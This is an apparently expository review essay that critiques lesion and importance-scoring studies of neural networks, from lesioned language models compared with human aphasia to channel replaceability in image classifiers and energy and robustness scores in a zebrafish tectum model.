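Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. Four of the seven types of matrix belonged to attention and three to the MLP blocks. The damaged models then responded to 20 prompts, with tasks such as describing a scene or repeating a phrase. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each response for 21 symptoms, including unclear meaning, invented words and repetition. This produced 112,426 scored records from 2,528 different lesions.

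Judged only by how often something went wrong, attention and MLP lesions looked similar. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of responses after attention lesions and 59.4% after MLP lesions. To compare the kinds of error, Roll and colleagues treated the rates of all 21 symptoms as a profile and calculated the distance between the two profiles:

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{21}(f_s - a_s)^2}$$

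Here *f<sub>s</sub>* and *a<sub>s</sub>* are the rates of symptom *s* after MLP and attention lesions of the same severity in the same layer of the same model. The average MLP and attention profiles were 3.73 percentage points apart (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66), and 8.05 points apart when the lesions removed whole matrices.

Severity alone does not seem to explain the difference, which was 4.60 points when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, and 3.25 when they compared lesions that produced responses of similar length. Additional training to follow instructions also changed severity far more than it changed the kind of error. Models with this training had 81% fewer symptoms than their base versions, but the two sets of profiles had an average correlation of 0.857.

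Still, 3.73 points is a small distance, and more than half of its square comes from one symptom, unclear meaning, which was 2.72 points more common after MLP lesions. Of the eight largest differences, only those for unclear meaning and false starts remained significant after correction for testing many symptoms. False starts were also more common after MLP lesions, which fits poorly with Roll and colleagues' summary that attention lesions particularly impair fluency, since they count false starts as a fluency problem.

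Choosing the lesioned weights at random adds uncertainty. In a smaller check on Gemma, the profiles for one attention matrix and the MLP matrices differed by 17.3 points, but removing a different random set of weights from the same matrix changed the profile by 13.5 points. Removing a whole matrix involves no such randomness, so the 8.05-point result is more convincing.

The scoring is another weak point. A second language model agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of the labels it checked. But the responses averaged only about 1.4 of 21 symptoms, and at that rate a scorer that never reported a symptom would agree with Gemini about 93% of the time. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that results for individual symptoms depend on the scorer.

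They also found that symptoms varied with the depth of the lesion. Grammatical errors and several problems with meaning peaked after lesions in early layers, while problems with fluency and the sounds of words peaked around 60% of the way through the network. Lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect. The peaks show where each symptom was relatively most common, not how common it was. The sound-related symptoms appeared in only about 0.2% of responses on average, so their peaks are based on relatively few cases.

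### Do lesioned models have types of aphasia?

Roll and colleagues report that two earlier studies claimed that lesions in language models reproduce recognised types of aphasia, such as Broca's or Wernicke's. To examine this claim, they scored 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech, for the same symptoms. A thousand texts came from each of five groups of people with different types of aphasia, and a thousand from people without it.

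| Symptom | Human texts | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic response | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Some lesions produced profiles closer to one type of aphasia than to others, which partly supports the earlier claims. But the closest match can still be poor. If a lesioned model's profile were 40 points from Broca's aphasia and 45 from Wernicke's, calling it "Broca-like" would be correct only in the sense that it is closer to Broca's than to Wernicke's.

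Symptoms also combined differently in the 306 human texts and 255 model texts that speech-language pathologists had labelled. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three in the model texts. Fifty of the human texts and none of the model texts fitted a template for a classical type of aphasia. A type of aphasia is a combination of symptoms, so these differences are stronger evidence against the claimed resemblance than a difference in any single symptom's rate.

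The repetition figures are less reliable for comparing the models with people. In the main experiment, the models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. When Roll and colleagues used random sampling and penalised repetition in Gemma, lesions to one type of MLP matrix no longer caused loops. The broad contrast between attention and MLP lesions remained after such changes, but how closely the models matched people in which symptoms occurred together depended on the sampling method.

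Roll and colleagues suggest that types of aphasia reflect how the human brain learns and processes language, and are not an inevitable result of damaging any language system. Their results fit that view, but the comparison can't isolate the brain's contribution, because the models produced text while the people spoke, and because zeroing part of a weight matrix is very different from a stroke.

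## Is being relevant to the task the same as being hard to replace?

Removing a component whose activity closely follows the right answer may reduce performance very little if another component carries the same signal. Conversely, a component that predicts the answer poorly by itself may supply something that no other component can. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* that importance scores for image networks mix relevance and replaceability, and they propose measuring each separately.

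Safaai and colleagues studied channels. A channel is the output of one filter, which the network applies at every position in an image to map where some pattern occurs. Task relevance is how well a channel's activity predicts the network's decision. Replaceability is how well other components can supply what the channel supplied. Safaai and colleagues count only other channels in the same layer, which they call peers, as possible replacements.

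### Measuring the two properties

The "local axis" has two measures. Input capture is how strongly a channel responds to variation in its input:

$$I_X(i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{s_i}{\sigma_0^2}\right)$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the variance of the channel's output. It depends on the channel's weights, *w<sub>i</sub>*, and on Σ<sub>X</sub>, which holds the variances and covariances of its inputs:

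$$s_i = w_i^{\top}\,\Sigma_X\,w_i$$

The constant σ₀² is the median value of *s<sub>i</sub>* in the layer, so a typical channel scores ½ ln 2, or about 0.35.

Peer overlap is how much a channel has in common with the other *N* − 1 channels in its layer, on average. If ρ<sub>ij</sub> is the correlation between channels *i* and *j*,

$$\bar{R}_X(i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho_{ij}^2)\right]$$

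The "target axis" concerns the network's margin, *T*, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. A positive margin means the network is right. Task relevance depends on the correlation between the margin and the channel's average activity over the image:

$$I(T;Y_i) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho_{T,i}^2)$$

Another measure on this axis is how much better a pair of channels predicts the margin than the better of the two does alone. Safaai and colleagues calculate all these figures from the intact network's responses to 5,000 training images. They treat the results as approximations because the logarithmic formulas give the exact amount of shared information only when the variables are normally distributed.

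Suppose a layer has five channels. Channels A and B each have a correlation of 0.6 with the margin. A has a correlation of 0.99 with a near-duplicate, A′, and is uncorrelated with the other three channels. B is uncorrelated with all of the other four channels.

| Channel | Task relevance | Peer overlap | Variance its peers can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.49 | 98% |
| B | 0.22 | 0 | 0% |

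Ranking by relevance gives a tie, while the overlap suggests that A is safer to remove. But A′ has at least as much overlap as A, and removing both A and A′ would lose the signal, as in the OR gate.

Averaging over all the peers also loses information. In a layer of 512 channels, one near-duplicate raises the average overlap by only 0.004. A channel that correlated at 0.087 with each of its 511 peers would get the same score. If those peers also correlated with one another at 0.087, together they could predict only about 9% of the channel's variance, compared with 98% for the near-duplicate.

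### Do the properties come apart in trained networks?

Safaai and colleagues trained three image classifiers, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, five times each from different random starting weights. Within a layer, the rank correlation between input capture and task relevance averaged 0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.08. They also grouped the channels once by the local measures and once by the target measures, and the two groupings agreed little more than expected by chance.

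The 0.012 figure is for input capture, but peer overlap is closer to what we normally mean by replaceability. The closest figure for overlap is its correlation of about 0.05 with a measure of shared task information that ranks channels almost exactly as task relevance does.

Input capture and relevance become less correlated during training. Their correlation was 0.71 in ResNet-18 and 0.72 in VGG-16 before training, 0.39 and 0.05 after ten passes through the training data, and 0.22 and 0.02 at the end. So in these runs ResNet-18 kept a modest correlation, which isn't visible in the pooled average of 0.012.

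A simple linear model suggests how training can separate them. The changes in a channel's weights that would most increase each measure point in these directions:

$$\text{input capture: } \Sigma_X w_i \qquad\quad \text{relevance: } c - \frac{w_i^\top c}{\sigma_0^2 + s_i}\,\Sigma_X w_i$$

The vector *c* contains each input's covariance with the margin. A channel captures more input by putting more weight on whatever varies most. It becomes more relevant by putting more weight on inputs that covary with the margin, minus a correction for the variance this adds. If the inputs that vary most are poor predictors of the margin, the two directions overlap little. In ResNet-18, they stayed nearly at right angles throughout training. The model shows that the measures can diverge, but it doesn't explain why they start out so closely aligned.

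The measurements behind the near-zero correlation are also open to doubt, because "task relevance" evidently depends a lot on how one measures it. When Safaai and colleagues estimated task information by a method that does not assume normal distributions, the new ranking of channels had average correlations of only 0.02 to 0.10 with the original ranking. Noise in the relevance measure would weaken its correlation with anything. The measure can't be pure noise, since it gave correlations above 0.7 before training. The link with input capture also stayed weak (at most 0.095) when they replaced the margin with five other targets.

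Correlation with the margin can also miss specialised channels. A channel might respond to every picture of a bed and to nothing else. If the network is as sure about beds as about other objects, the channel's activity doesn't correlate with the margin, so its relevance is zero. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with average accuracy, but here it arises without a lesion.

Input capture has a different weakness. In these networks, doubling a filter's weights leaves the network's output essentially unchanged, because the batch normalisation after each filter halves the result. But it quadruples *s<sub>i</sub>* and raises a typical channel's input capture from 0.35 to 0.80. Input capture can therefore rank channels differently in two networks that compute the same function. Peer overlap and relevance don't have this problem, because rescaling a variable leaves its correlations unchanged.

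### Rebuilding a channel from its peers

To test replaceability directly, Safaai and colleagues removed 2,720 channels one at a time, with the weights fixed. For each channel, they also fitted a linear formula that predicted its output from eight of its peers, and inserted the prediction in place of the missing output. They then calculated

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{lesion}} - \Delta L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{\Delta L_{\text{lesion}}}$$

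If a lesion raises the loss by 0.010 and the rebuilt channel brings the rise down to 0.003, the recovery is 70%.

Many lesions did almost no harm, which makes the fraction of damage recovered unstable, so the main figures cover only lesions that raised the loss by more than 0.001. Rebuilding the channel reduced the damage in 84.3% of these cases and recovered a median of 68.7% of it. With a stricter threshold of 0.005, rebuilding reduced the damage in 89.9% of cases and recovered a median of 79.9%.

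Reconstruction accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.423 with recovery, compared with 0.225 for task relevance. Among channels of similar relevance, its correlation with recovery was 0.218, while input capture had almost no relationship with recovery. Part of the link between reconstruction accuracy and recovery is true by construction, since a perfect copy of a channel would undo the lesion completely. The more informative finding is that eight peers were so often enough.

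But the peers were also present during the ordinary lesion, and the loss still rose. Later layers had fixed weights and did not combine the peers as the formula did. So the experiment shows that much of the lost signal was still available in the layer. It does not show that the network could use that signal without the researcher's help, as self-repair would require.

When a removed channel is not rebuilt, the local measures predict damage only slightly better than weight size does. Across 130,400 channel measurements, weight size explained 2.5% of the variation in damage within layers, while input capture and peer overlap together explained 3.8%. When two channels had the same input capture, removing the one with more overlap did less damage in 55.3% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. With so many measurements, the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small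 to help much in predicting the damage from a particular lesion.

The number of peers needed to predict a channel also changes with depth. In the early layers, 28 to 48% of channels had a single peer that could predict them almost as well as all their peers together. In the deepest layers, 67 to 78% of channels needed at least ten peers to reach that level. Removing channels that needed many peers also tended to do more damage. A deep channel may be recoverable in principle, but only from a large group of peers that stays intact.

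### Pruning

Importance scores are most often used for pruning, which means permanently removing components to make a network smaller or faster. Safaai and colleagues removed between 10% and 95% of the channels according to various scores, retrained each network briefly, and measured its accuracy. They summarised each scoring method by how much accuracy it preserved over a range of savings in computation.

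The best method based on local measures beat the best one based on target measures by 8.0 points on ResNet-18, 6.6 on VGG-16 and 10.1 on MobileNetV2. It also did better in all 11 other combinations of network and image dataset. But on ResNet-18, the best local method also used gradients to decide how to distribute the cuts. A simpler local method that didn't do this beat the best target method by only about two points.

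A second comparison included more methods and covered a narrower range of savings:

| Method | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best local score | 66.9 | 48.3 | 42.0 |
| Best target score | 60.6 | 44.8 | 34.6 |
| Weight size | 39.3 | 56.3 | 31.3 |
| Random choice | 61.4 | 52.3 | 28.5 |

Local scores still beat target scores on every network. But on VGG-16, choosing channels by weight size or at random worked better than using either score. Random choice also narrowly beat the best target score on ResNet-18. One possible reason is that ranking all the channels in a network together can remove almost all of a single layer, which random choice rarely does. Safaai and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how pruning is spread across layers and how much retraining follows, and they don't claim to have found the best pruning method.

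The retraining also limits what pruning can show about the original network. A channel that is safe to prune may, like Miao and Dobs's face units, be one that the remaining channels can learn to replace, even if the original network relied on it.

Weight size is a popular measure of importance because it takes very little computation. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on individual connections by comparing the largest 10% of weights with the 10% whose removal most reduced accuracy. The two sets overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Removing the largest 10% and retraining left accuracy 10 to 20% below its original level, but nearly all the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. Size therefore seems to identify a few individual weights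 that are hard to replace, but is a poor guide to the rest.

Scores calculated once, in the intact network, also go out of date during pruning. In the five-channel example, A and A′ each look safe to remove until the other is gone. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) describes a method that removes a small group of low-scoring neurons and then recalculates every score before removing more. If A is removed first, the recalculated scores could show that A′ no longer has a duplicate.

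### Vulnerability

Another approach is to measure directly how much task information would disappear with a neuron. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, define a neuron's vulnerability as

$$v_i = \frac{I(X;Y) - I(X_{-i};Y)}{I(X;Y)}$$

*I*(*X*;*Y*) measures how much the whole layer's activity reduces uncertainty about the correct label *Y*, and *I*(*X*<sub>−*i*</sub>;*Y*) is the same quantity without neuron *i*. Vulnerability is therefore the share of the layer's task information that is lost when neuron *i* is left out.

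Three small systems show how being hard to replace differs from being relevant. Each has three neurons that are either on or off, and the correct answer is one bit.

| Arrangement | Information in one neuron alone | Information lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| All three neurons copy the answer | 1 bit | 0 |
| The answer is whether an odd number of neurons are on | 0 | 1 bit |
| Only neuron 1 copies the answer | 1 bit for neuron 1, 0 for the others | 1 bit for neuron 1, 0 for the others |

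Every neuron in the first system is as relevant as possible but completely replaceable. In the second system, all three neurons are irreplaceable, even though none of them predicts the answer by itself. A neuron's relevance, measured on its own, therefore does not determine how replaceable it is.

Gutknecht and colleagues applied the measure to ten small networks that classified handwritten digits. Three layers of each network had only five neurons. The calculation works as follows:

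1. The network rounds each neuron's activity to one of eight levels, both in training and in use.
2. The researchers run the 60,000 training images and count how often each pattern of activity in a layer occurs with each digit.
3. From the counts, they calculate how much knowing the full pattern reduces uncertainty about the digit.
4. They repeat the calculation with neuron *i* left out, so that patterns differing only in that neuron merge. The information lost, divided by the original total, is *v<sub>i</sub>*.

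Without the rounding, almost every image would produce its own pattern, and the layer would seem to identify every digit perfectly with or without any given neuron.

They then set each of the 150 neurons to zero in turn. The rank correlation between vulnerability and lost accuracy was 0.72 overall, and 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 within the three layers. None of the usual alternatives, including weight size, average activity and a gradient-based estimate of importance, had a significant correlation in all three layers.

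As a further test, Gutknecht and colleagues trained networks with dropout, silencing one random neuron in a layer on every training step. This reduced the layer's average vulnerability about a hundredfold. Removing a neuron from that layer after training lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9% in the ordinary networks. Dropout probably also trained the later layers to work with a missing neuron, so the fall in vulnerability may not explain all of the improvement.

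These correlations are much stronger than the ones for channels, but the settings are hardly comparable. Removing one of five neurons is a large loss, whereas the image classifiers had many more channels per layer. The calculation also probably wouldn't work as well in wide layers. Five neurons with eight levels have 32,768 possible patterns, which 60,000 images can cover reasonably well, but ten neurons have more than a billion. In a much larger network that reconstructed pictures of faces, vulnerability was zero in every layer, to within numerical error. The layers may have been that redundant, but the calculation would also give zero if nearly every image had its own pattern.

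### Available information and usable information

Gutknecht and colleagues also work out why vulnerability cannot predict lesion damage perfectly. With the usual logarithmic loss, the damage from removing neuron *i* is exactly

$$\Delta L_i = v_i\, I(X;Y) + (M_{\text{lesioned}} - M_{\text{intact}})$$

The mismatch, *M*, is how far the network's predictions fall short of the best possible predictions from the same layer. The first term is information that no later layer could recover, even with the best retraining. The rest depends on how well the existing later layers use the information that remains.

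Suppose three neurons all copy the answer, but the next layer reads only neuron 1. Neuron 1 has a vulnerability of zero because the other two still carry the answer, yet removing neuron 1 ruins the output. All of this damage comes from mismatch, so rebuilding neuron 1 from neuron 2, much as Safaai and colleagues rebuilt channels, would undo it. The high recovery in their experiment suggests that mismatch causes a good part of ordinary lesion damage in image classifiers.

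A neuron can also be hard to replace but irrelevant to the task. It may be the only source of some information that the later layers ignore. Its vulnerability would be positive, but removing it might do no harm.

Vulnerability also combines the two properties that Safaai's group set out to separate. A neuron scores zero if it carries no information about the answer, or if it carries the whole answer but has a duplicate. This is useful for predicting damage, because either neuron would be safe to remove if the later layers could adjust. Telling the two kinds of neuron apart requires measuring relevance as well.

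### When is one score enough?

For an engineer pruning a network for a fixed task, the performance loss on that task is often the only number needed. It is the most direct measure of whether the network will stay accurate without a component, and for this purpose it doesn't matter whether the component was irrelevant or had a substitute.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) make this case for whole layers of language models in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. A layer that changes its input only slightly can still matter, because later layers can amplify the change. Layer 16 of a model called OLMo hardly changes its input, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten test datasets. A popular shortcut ranks layers by how much they change the direction of the internal vectors passing through them. Across three models,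 this measure correlated only weakly to moderately with the accuracy lost when a layer was removed. When they ranked the layers of LLaMA-3-8B by lost accuracy instead, they could remove 22% of them and keep accuracy above 75% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning.

Their score is the share of above-chance accuracy that disappears with the layer:

$$1 - \frac{\max(\text{accuracy without the layer} - \text{chance},\, 0)}{\text{intact accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

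If accuracy falls from 75% to 50% on questions with four options, the score is 0.5, but only for that task. Removing one layer of Mistral, another language model, raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by about 25% and lowered it on a set of programming problems by about 6%. An engineer who needed both abilities would have to look at the two scores separately, and one who wanted to remove several layers would also have to test the effect of removing them together.

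A removal score is much less useful for learning what a component contributes. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared two interventions on the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small as it completed factual sentences. They either set a block's output at the last word to zero or replaced it with the block's output from another prompt. The first MLP block ranked ninth of 24 under zeroing but first under swapping, which disturbed the answer 2.3 times as much, by a measure based on squared changes. In one case, a swap moved the right answer, "Yahoo", from first place to 95th.

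This result shows that the block carries information about the answer that later steps use, which its rank under zeroing would not suggest. It does not show that the model needs this block most, because a wrong signal can do more harm than a missing one, as Li and Janson showed in their work on spoofing. Guo and colleagues then varied what the two prompts had in common. The effect of swapping the first MLP block fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when both prompts were about the same kind of fact, such as a person's citizenship, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject. For the tenth attention layer, sharing a subject reduced the effect more, from 0.067 to 0.014. The first MLP block therefore seems to carry mainly information about the kind of fact requested, and the attention layer mainly information about the subject.

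## Does scoring energy cost and robustness separately solve the problem?

Li and colleagues proposed replacing global performance loss with separate scores for energy cost and robustness. In May 2026 they tried this on a model of the zebrafish optic tectum, the fish's counterpart of the superior colliculus. They reported that a small group of neurons uses energy efficiently while a larger group keeps the network stable, but their own figures don't support that division.

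### The model and its two scores

The model is a wiring diagram with 52 nodes, each representing a category of neuron rather than a single cell. Some nodes represent retinal cells that bring in visual signals. Others represent tectal interneurons (TINs), which connect cells within the tectum, or projection neurons, which carry signals out of it. The diagram has 938 of the 2,704 possible directed connections, and each connection's value is an estimate of how likely one category is to connect to another.

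Li and colleagues ran this diagram as a spiking network. Each unit adds up its input, loses some of the total over time, and emits a spike when the total reaches a threshold. They trained the network for 60 epochs to predict the Lorenz system, three equations that produce chaotic motion:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z$$

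Here *x*, *y* and *z* describe the system's current state, and σ, ρ and β are constants. Tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly, which makes distant predictions difficult. The network had to predict up to 100 time steps ahead. Fish do not perform this task, which Li and colleagues list among the study's limitations. They wanted a demanding nonlinear problem for comparing lesions.

After training, they disabled one group of nodes at a time, along with every connection into or out of the group, and did not retrain the network. They had defined the groups by layer, cell shape, role and so on, so one node could belong to several. For each lesion they recorded the mean squared error, *E*, and the number of spikes. From these they calculated a Robustness Sensitivity Index (RSI) and an Energy Sensitivity Index (ESI):

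$$\text{RSI} = \frac{E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}}{E_{\text{before}}}, \qquad \text{ESI} = \frac{\text{percentage change in spikes}}{|\text{percentage change in } E| + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. ESI is negative when a lesion reduces the spike count. A value close to zero means that removing the group greatly reduces accuracy for each spike saved. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the group uses its spikes efficiently, and a high RSI as a sign that it stabilises the network.

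The intact network had an error of 0.9318 and produced about 3,349 spikes per sample. Li and colleagues singled out two groups. The ns_TIN group has two nodes, apparently one excitatory and one inhibitory, and the superficial_TIN group has 22. The "ns" probably means "non-stratified", a label that ZFIN, the zebrafish research database, uses for tectal interneurons with diffuse branches.

Removing ns_TIN cut spikes by 5.8% and raised the error by 0.1046, or 11.2%. Removing superficial_TIN cut spikes by 63.7% and raised the error by 0.8112, or 87.1%. The scores are therefore

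$$\text{ns\_TIN:}\quad \text{RSI} = \frac{0.1046}{0.9318} \approx 0.11, \qquad \text{ESI} \approx \frac{-5.8}{11.2} \approx -0.52$$

$$\text{superficial\_TIN:}\quad \text{RSI} = \frac{0.8112}{0.9318} \approx 0.87, \qquad \text{ESI} \approx \frac{-63.7}{87.1} \approx -0.73$$

These values agree with the published scores to within about 1%. Apart from the group that receives the visual input, ns_TIN had the ESI closest to zero, and Li and colleagues call it an "energy-efficient information gate". The superficial_TIN group had the highest RSI, and they call it a "feedback-like stabilizing candidate". They conclude that the two groups differ in what they do as well as in overall importance.

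### A robustness score without a disturbance

RSI is each lesion's global performance loss divided by the same number, 0.9318, so ranking the groups by RSI gives the same order as ranking them by loss. Li and colleagues lesioned the network before calculating RSI, but they did not add noise to the input or disturb the network in any other way.

In the invented image classifier, component B matters only under noise, but a researcher could not learn this by calculating RSI on clean images alone or on the mixed test set. On clean images, A scores (20 − 10)/10 = 1 and B scores 0. On the mixed test set, both score (25 − 15)/15 ≈ 0.67.

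Li and colleagues acknowledge that RSI does not directly measure robustness. They could fairly reply that surviving the loss of a part is a kind of robustness. But in that sense every lesion study measures robustness, and the robustness axis is the same single score they set out to replace.

### An energy score that contains the same loss

ESI does use a second measurement, the spike count. But its denominator is the performance loss again. Ignoring ε,

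$$\text{ESI} = \frac{\text{percentage change in spikes}}{100 \times |\text{RSI}|}$$

If two lesions save the same number of spikes but one does twice as much damage, the more damaging one looks twice as good on both scores, because its RSI is twice as high and its ESI is half as far from zero.

ESI is a ratio, so it also doesn't show how large an effect is. A lesion that removes 1% of the spikes and raises the error by 2% scores −0.5, and so does one that removes 40% of the spikes and raises the error by 80%. The formula also doesn't distinguish a rise in error from a fall, so a lesion that removes 5% of the spikes scores −0.5 whether it raises or lowers the error by 10%. Li and colleagues avoid that confusion by ranking only lesions that increase the error.

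Component C in the invented classifier poses a more serious problem, because it has the clearest effect on energy of the three components, but its energy score depends on an arbitrary constant. Removing C raises the spike count by 40% and leaves the error unchanged, so its ESI is 40/ε. That is 4,000 with ε = 0.01 and 400,000 with ε = 0.0001.

Li and colleagues publish a top-five list for each score, and three groups appear in both. If the scores picked out different kinds of component, we might expect different groups to lead the two lists. For each of the three shared groups, multiplying ESI by the percentage rise in error gives the change in spikes.

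| Group removed | Fall in spikes | Rise in error | RSI | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ns_TIN | 5.8% | 11.2% | 0.11 | −0.51 |
| RGC_input (visual input) | 13.1% | 42.5% | 0.43 | −0.31 |
| S12_group | 40.8% | 73.6% | 0.74 | −0.55 |
| superficial_TIN | 63.7% | 87.1% | 0.87 | −0.73 |

These groups rank in the same order by lost spikes and by added error. Removing superficial_TIN eliminated more spikes and added more error than removing ns_TIN, so the two groups do not show a double dissociation.

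S12_group, which Li and colleagues define by layer, fits their interpretation especially poorly. Its ESI is close to ns_TIN's, and its RSI is second only to superficial_TIN's. By the reasoning they apply to those two groups, S12_group should be nearly as good a candidate for both roles.

### Are spikes a fair measure of energy?

*Energy-Aware Spike Budgeting for Continual Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual argument for counting spikes. On chips designed for spiking networks, such as Intel's Loihi, each spike triggers work at the connections it reaches, and this work accounts for most of the power that varies with activity. The paper leaves out the power that the chip uses even when idle, on the grounds that it doesn't differ between models.

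Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) object in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* that moving data and reading memory often use more energy than the arithmetic. In their calculations, a chip also reads and rewrites each neuron's internal state at every time step, whether or not the neuron fires. For typical hardware and five time steps, they estimate that a spiking network uses less energy than an equivalent conventional one only if fewer than about 5.7% of its possible spikes occur.

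That threshold applies to comparisons between two kinds of network, but Li and colleagues compare lesions within one, where a spike count is easier to defend. They also say the count is only a proxy for energy. Using the spike count as a proxy is a smaller problem than dividing it by the loss.

### Two nodes against twenty-two

The two highlighted groups also differ greatly in size. Removing either ns_TIN or superficial_TIN lowered the spike count by 2.9% per node, so the low "footprint" of ns_TIN seems to reflect only how few nodes it has. Removing ns_TIN raised the error by 0.052 per node, compared with 0.037 for superficial_TIN, so by that measure superficial_TIN, the supposed stabiliser, is the less important of the two.

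Averages per node are crude, because damage need not grow in proportion to the number of nodes removed. But this only strengthens the suspicion that size explains the result. Imagine a network of identical nodes, with no specialisation at all, in which removing *k* nodes has these effects:

$$\text{fall in spikes} = 2.9k\%, \qquad \text{rise in error} = 6.2\,k^{0.854}\%$$

The exponent is below 1, so each removal adds slightly less damage than the one before. Removing any two nodes would give an RSI of 0.11 and an ESI of −0.52, the scores of the "gate". Removing any 22 would give 0.87 and −0.73, the scores of the "stabiliser". The match shows that interchangeable nodes could have produced these scores. It doesn't show that the zebrafish nodes are interchangeable, because a curve with two adjustable constants can pass through any two such points.

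A comparison with random lesions of the same size would help settle the matter, but Li and colleagues report none. For ns_TIN, the comparison could include every possible pair of nodes, because 52 nodes form only 1,326 pairs. For superficial_TIN, a random sample would be enough. *Habit learning is associated with efficiently controlled network dynamics* (2025) used such a sample to test which connections mattered in a model of macaque brain networks, comparing each simulated lesion with 1,000 random ones that removed the same number of connections.

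Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) show in *ApproxBrain* how much this control can change a conclusion. In a model of 2,488 neurons from a fly's nerve cord, they used a search procedure to find sets of neurons whose removal would damage the network as little as possible. Then they removed the same number of neurons at random.

| Neurons removed | Damage, chosen by search | Damage, chosen at random |
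|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| 95 | 0.195 | 0.207 |
| 142 | 0.333 | 0.309 |
| 276 | 0.490 | 0.502 |

Here the damage depended almost entirely on how many neurons they removed, and hardly at all on which ones. Without the random lesions, they might have presented the neurons that survived the search as a special core circuit.

The number of neurons removed does not always explain the damage. The nerve-cord model had no inhibitory neurons, but Mahdavi and colleagues also tested a model of the fly's whole central nervous system that did. Removing 62,844 neurons chosen by their search caused almost no damage (0.007) in that model, while removing the same number at random caused far more (0.727). In a third model, which simulates walking, a 148-neuron circuit worked in all 32 test runs but failed in all 32 when they replaced three particular neurons with three random ones. The zebrafish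 network could resemble any of these models, so the comparison has to be made in that network.

The evidence that the zebrafish wiring matters has a similar gap. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) first found that a network with the wiring of a fly's visual system seemed to learn faster than a randomly wired one. After five training steps, its error was 0.514, compared with 0.698 for the random network, and its units were only about a third as active. But both networks had started from weights already trained on the fly's wiring. When both started from the same untrained weights, the advantage in error disappeared and the difference in activity shrank from 1.21 to 0.03. The remaining difference in activity also disappeared when the comparison was with a rewired network that kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing connections.

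Dhiman trained for no more than ten steps, and the rewired networks kept at least two thirds of their original connections, so the study does not show whether the fly's wiring helps in the long run. The study is still a good reason to want a rewired version of the 52-node network. If groups of the same size and number of connections had similar scores in the rewired version, the scores would reflect those properties and not anything particular to the zebrafish tectum.

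### Worse than predicting the average

The intact network was also poor at its task. Li and colleagues report an *R*² of 0.0751, which means that its predictions accounted for about 7.5% of the variation in the correct answers. *R*² compares a network's error with the variance of the answers, which is the error from always predicting their average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E}{\text{variance}}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{0.9318}{1 - 0.0751} \approx 1.007$$

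If both published figures pool the same predictions in the same way, a forecaster that ignored the input and always predicted the average would have an error of about 1.01.

| Forecaster | Error | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.932 | 0.075 |
| Always predict the average | 1.007 | 0 |
| Network without ns_TIN | 1.036 | −0.03 |
| Network without superficial_TIN | 1.743 | −0.73 |

Both lesioned networks did worse than a forecaster that uses no information about the current state of the system. Lesioning any of the top five groups by RSI has the same result, because a lesion with an RSI of just 0.081 erases the intact network's small advantage over that forecaster.

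If removing superficial_TIN had destroyed everything useful the network had learned and left it predicting the average, the error would have risen by 0.076, but it rose by 0.811. More than nine tenths of the increase therefore came from predictions that were worse than simply predicting the average. The Lorenz values appear to have a standard deviation of about 1, so a constant output 0.86 above the average would produce the same error of 1.74. After losing 22 of its 52 nodes and nearly two thirds of its spikes, the network might well send its final step a signal far outside the range that step was trained on, which can cause errors this large.

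Li and Janson's distinction between missing and misleading information applies here, because disabling a group amounts to setting its output to zero. Reporting the correlation between predictions and answers after each lesion would be an easy check, since a constant shift or a change of scale doesn't affect a correlation. Li and colleagues give this correlation for the intact network (0.28) but not for the lesioned ones.

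The result for the visual input group points the same way. Removing it left an error of about 1.33, well below the 1.74 without superficial_TIN. The group is described as an input port, which suggests that the Lorenz data enter the network only through it. If so, the network did better with no input than with input but without superficial_TIN. That looks more like disruption than the loss of a stabiliser, but a defender could reply that losing a stabiliser would also make a network go badly wrong, and we can't tell from error alone which explanation is right.

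Li and colleagues acknowledge the low *R*² and ask readers to treat the experiment as a comparison of lesions, not as a demonstration of good forecasting. But even a comparison needs a network that works before it is lesioned. Mahdavi and colleagues have a formal rule to discard any run in which the intact network fails at its task, because such a run can't show whether a lesion preserves the ability.

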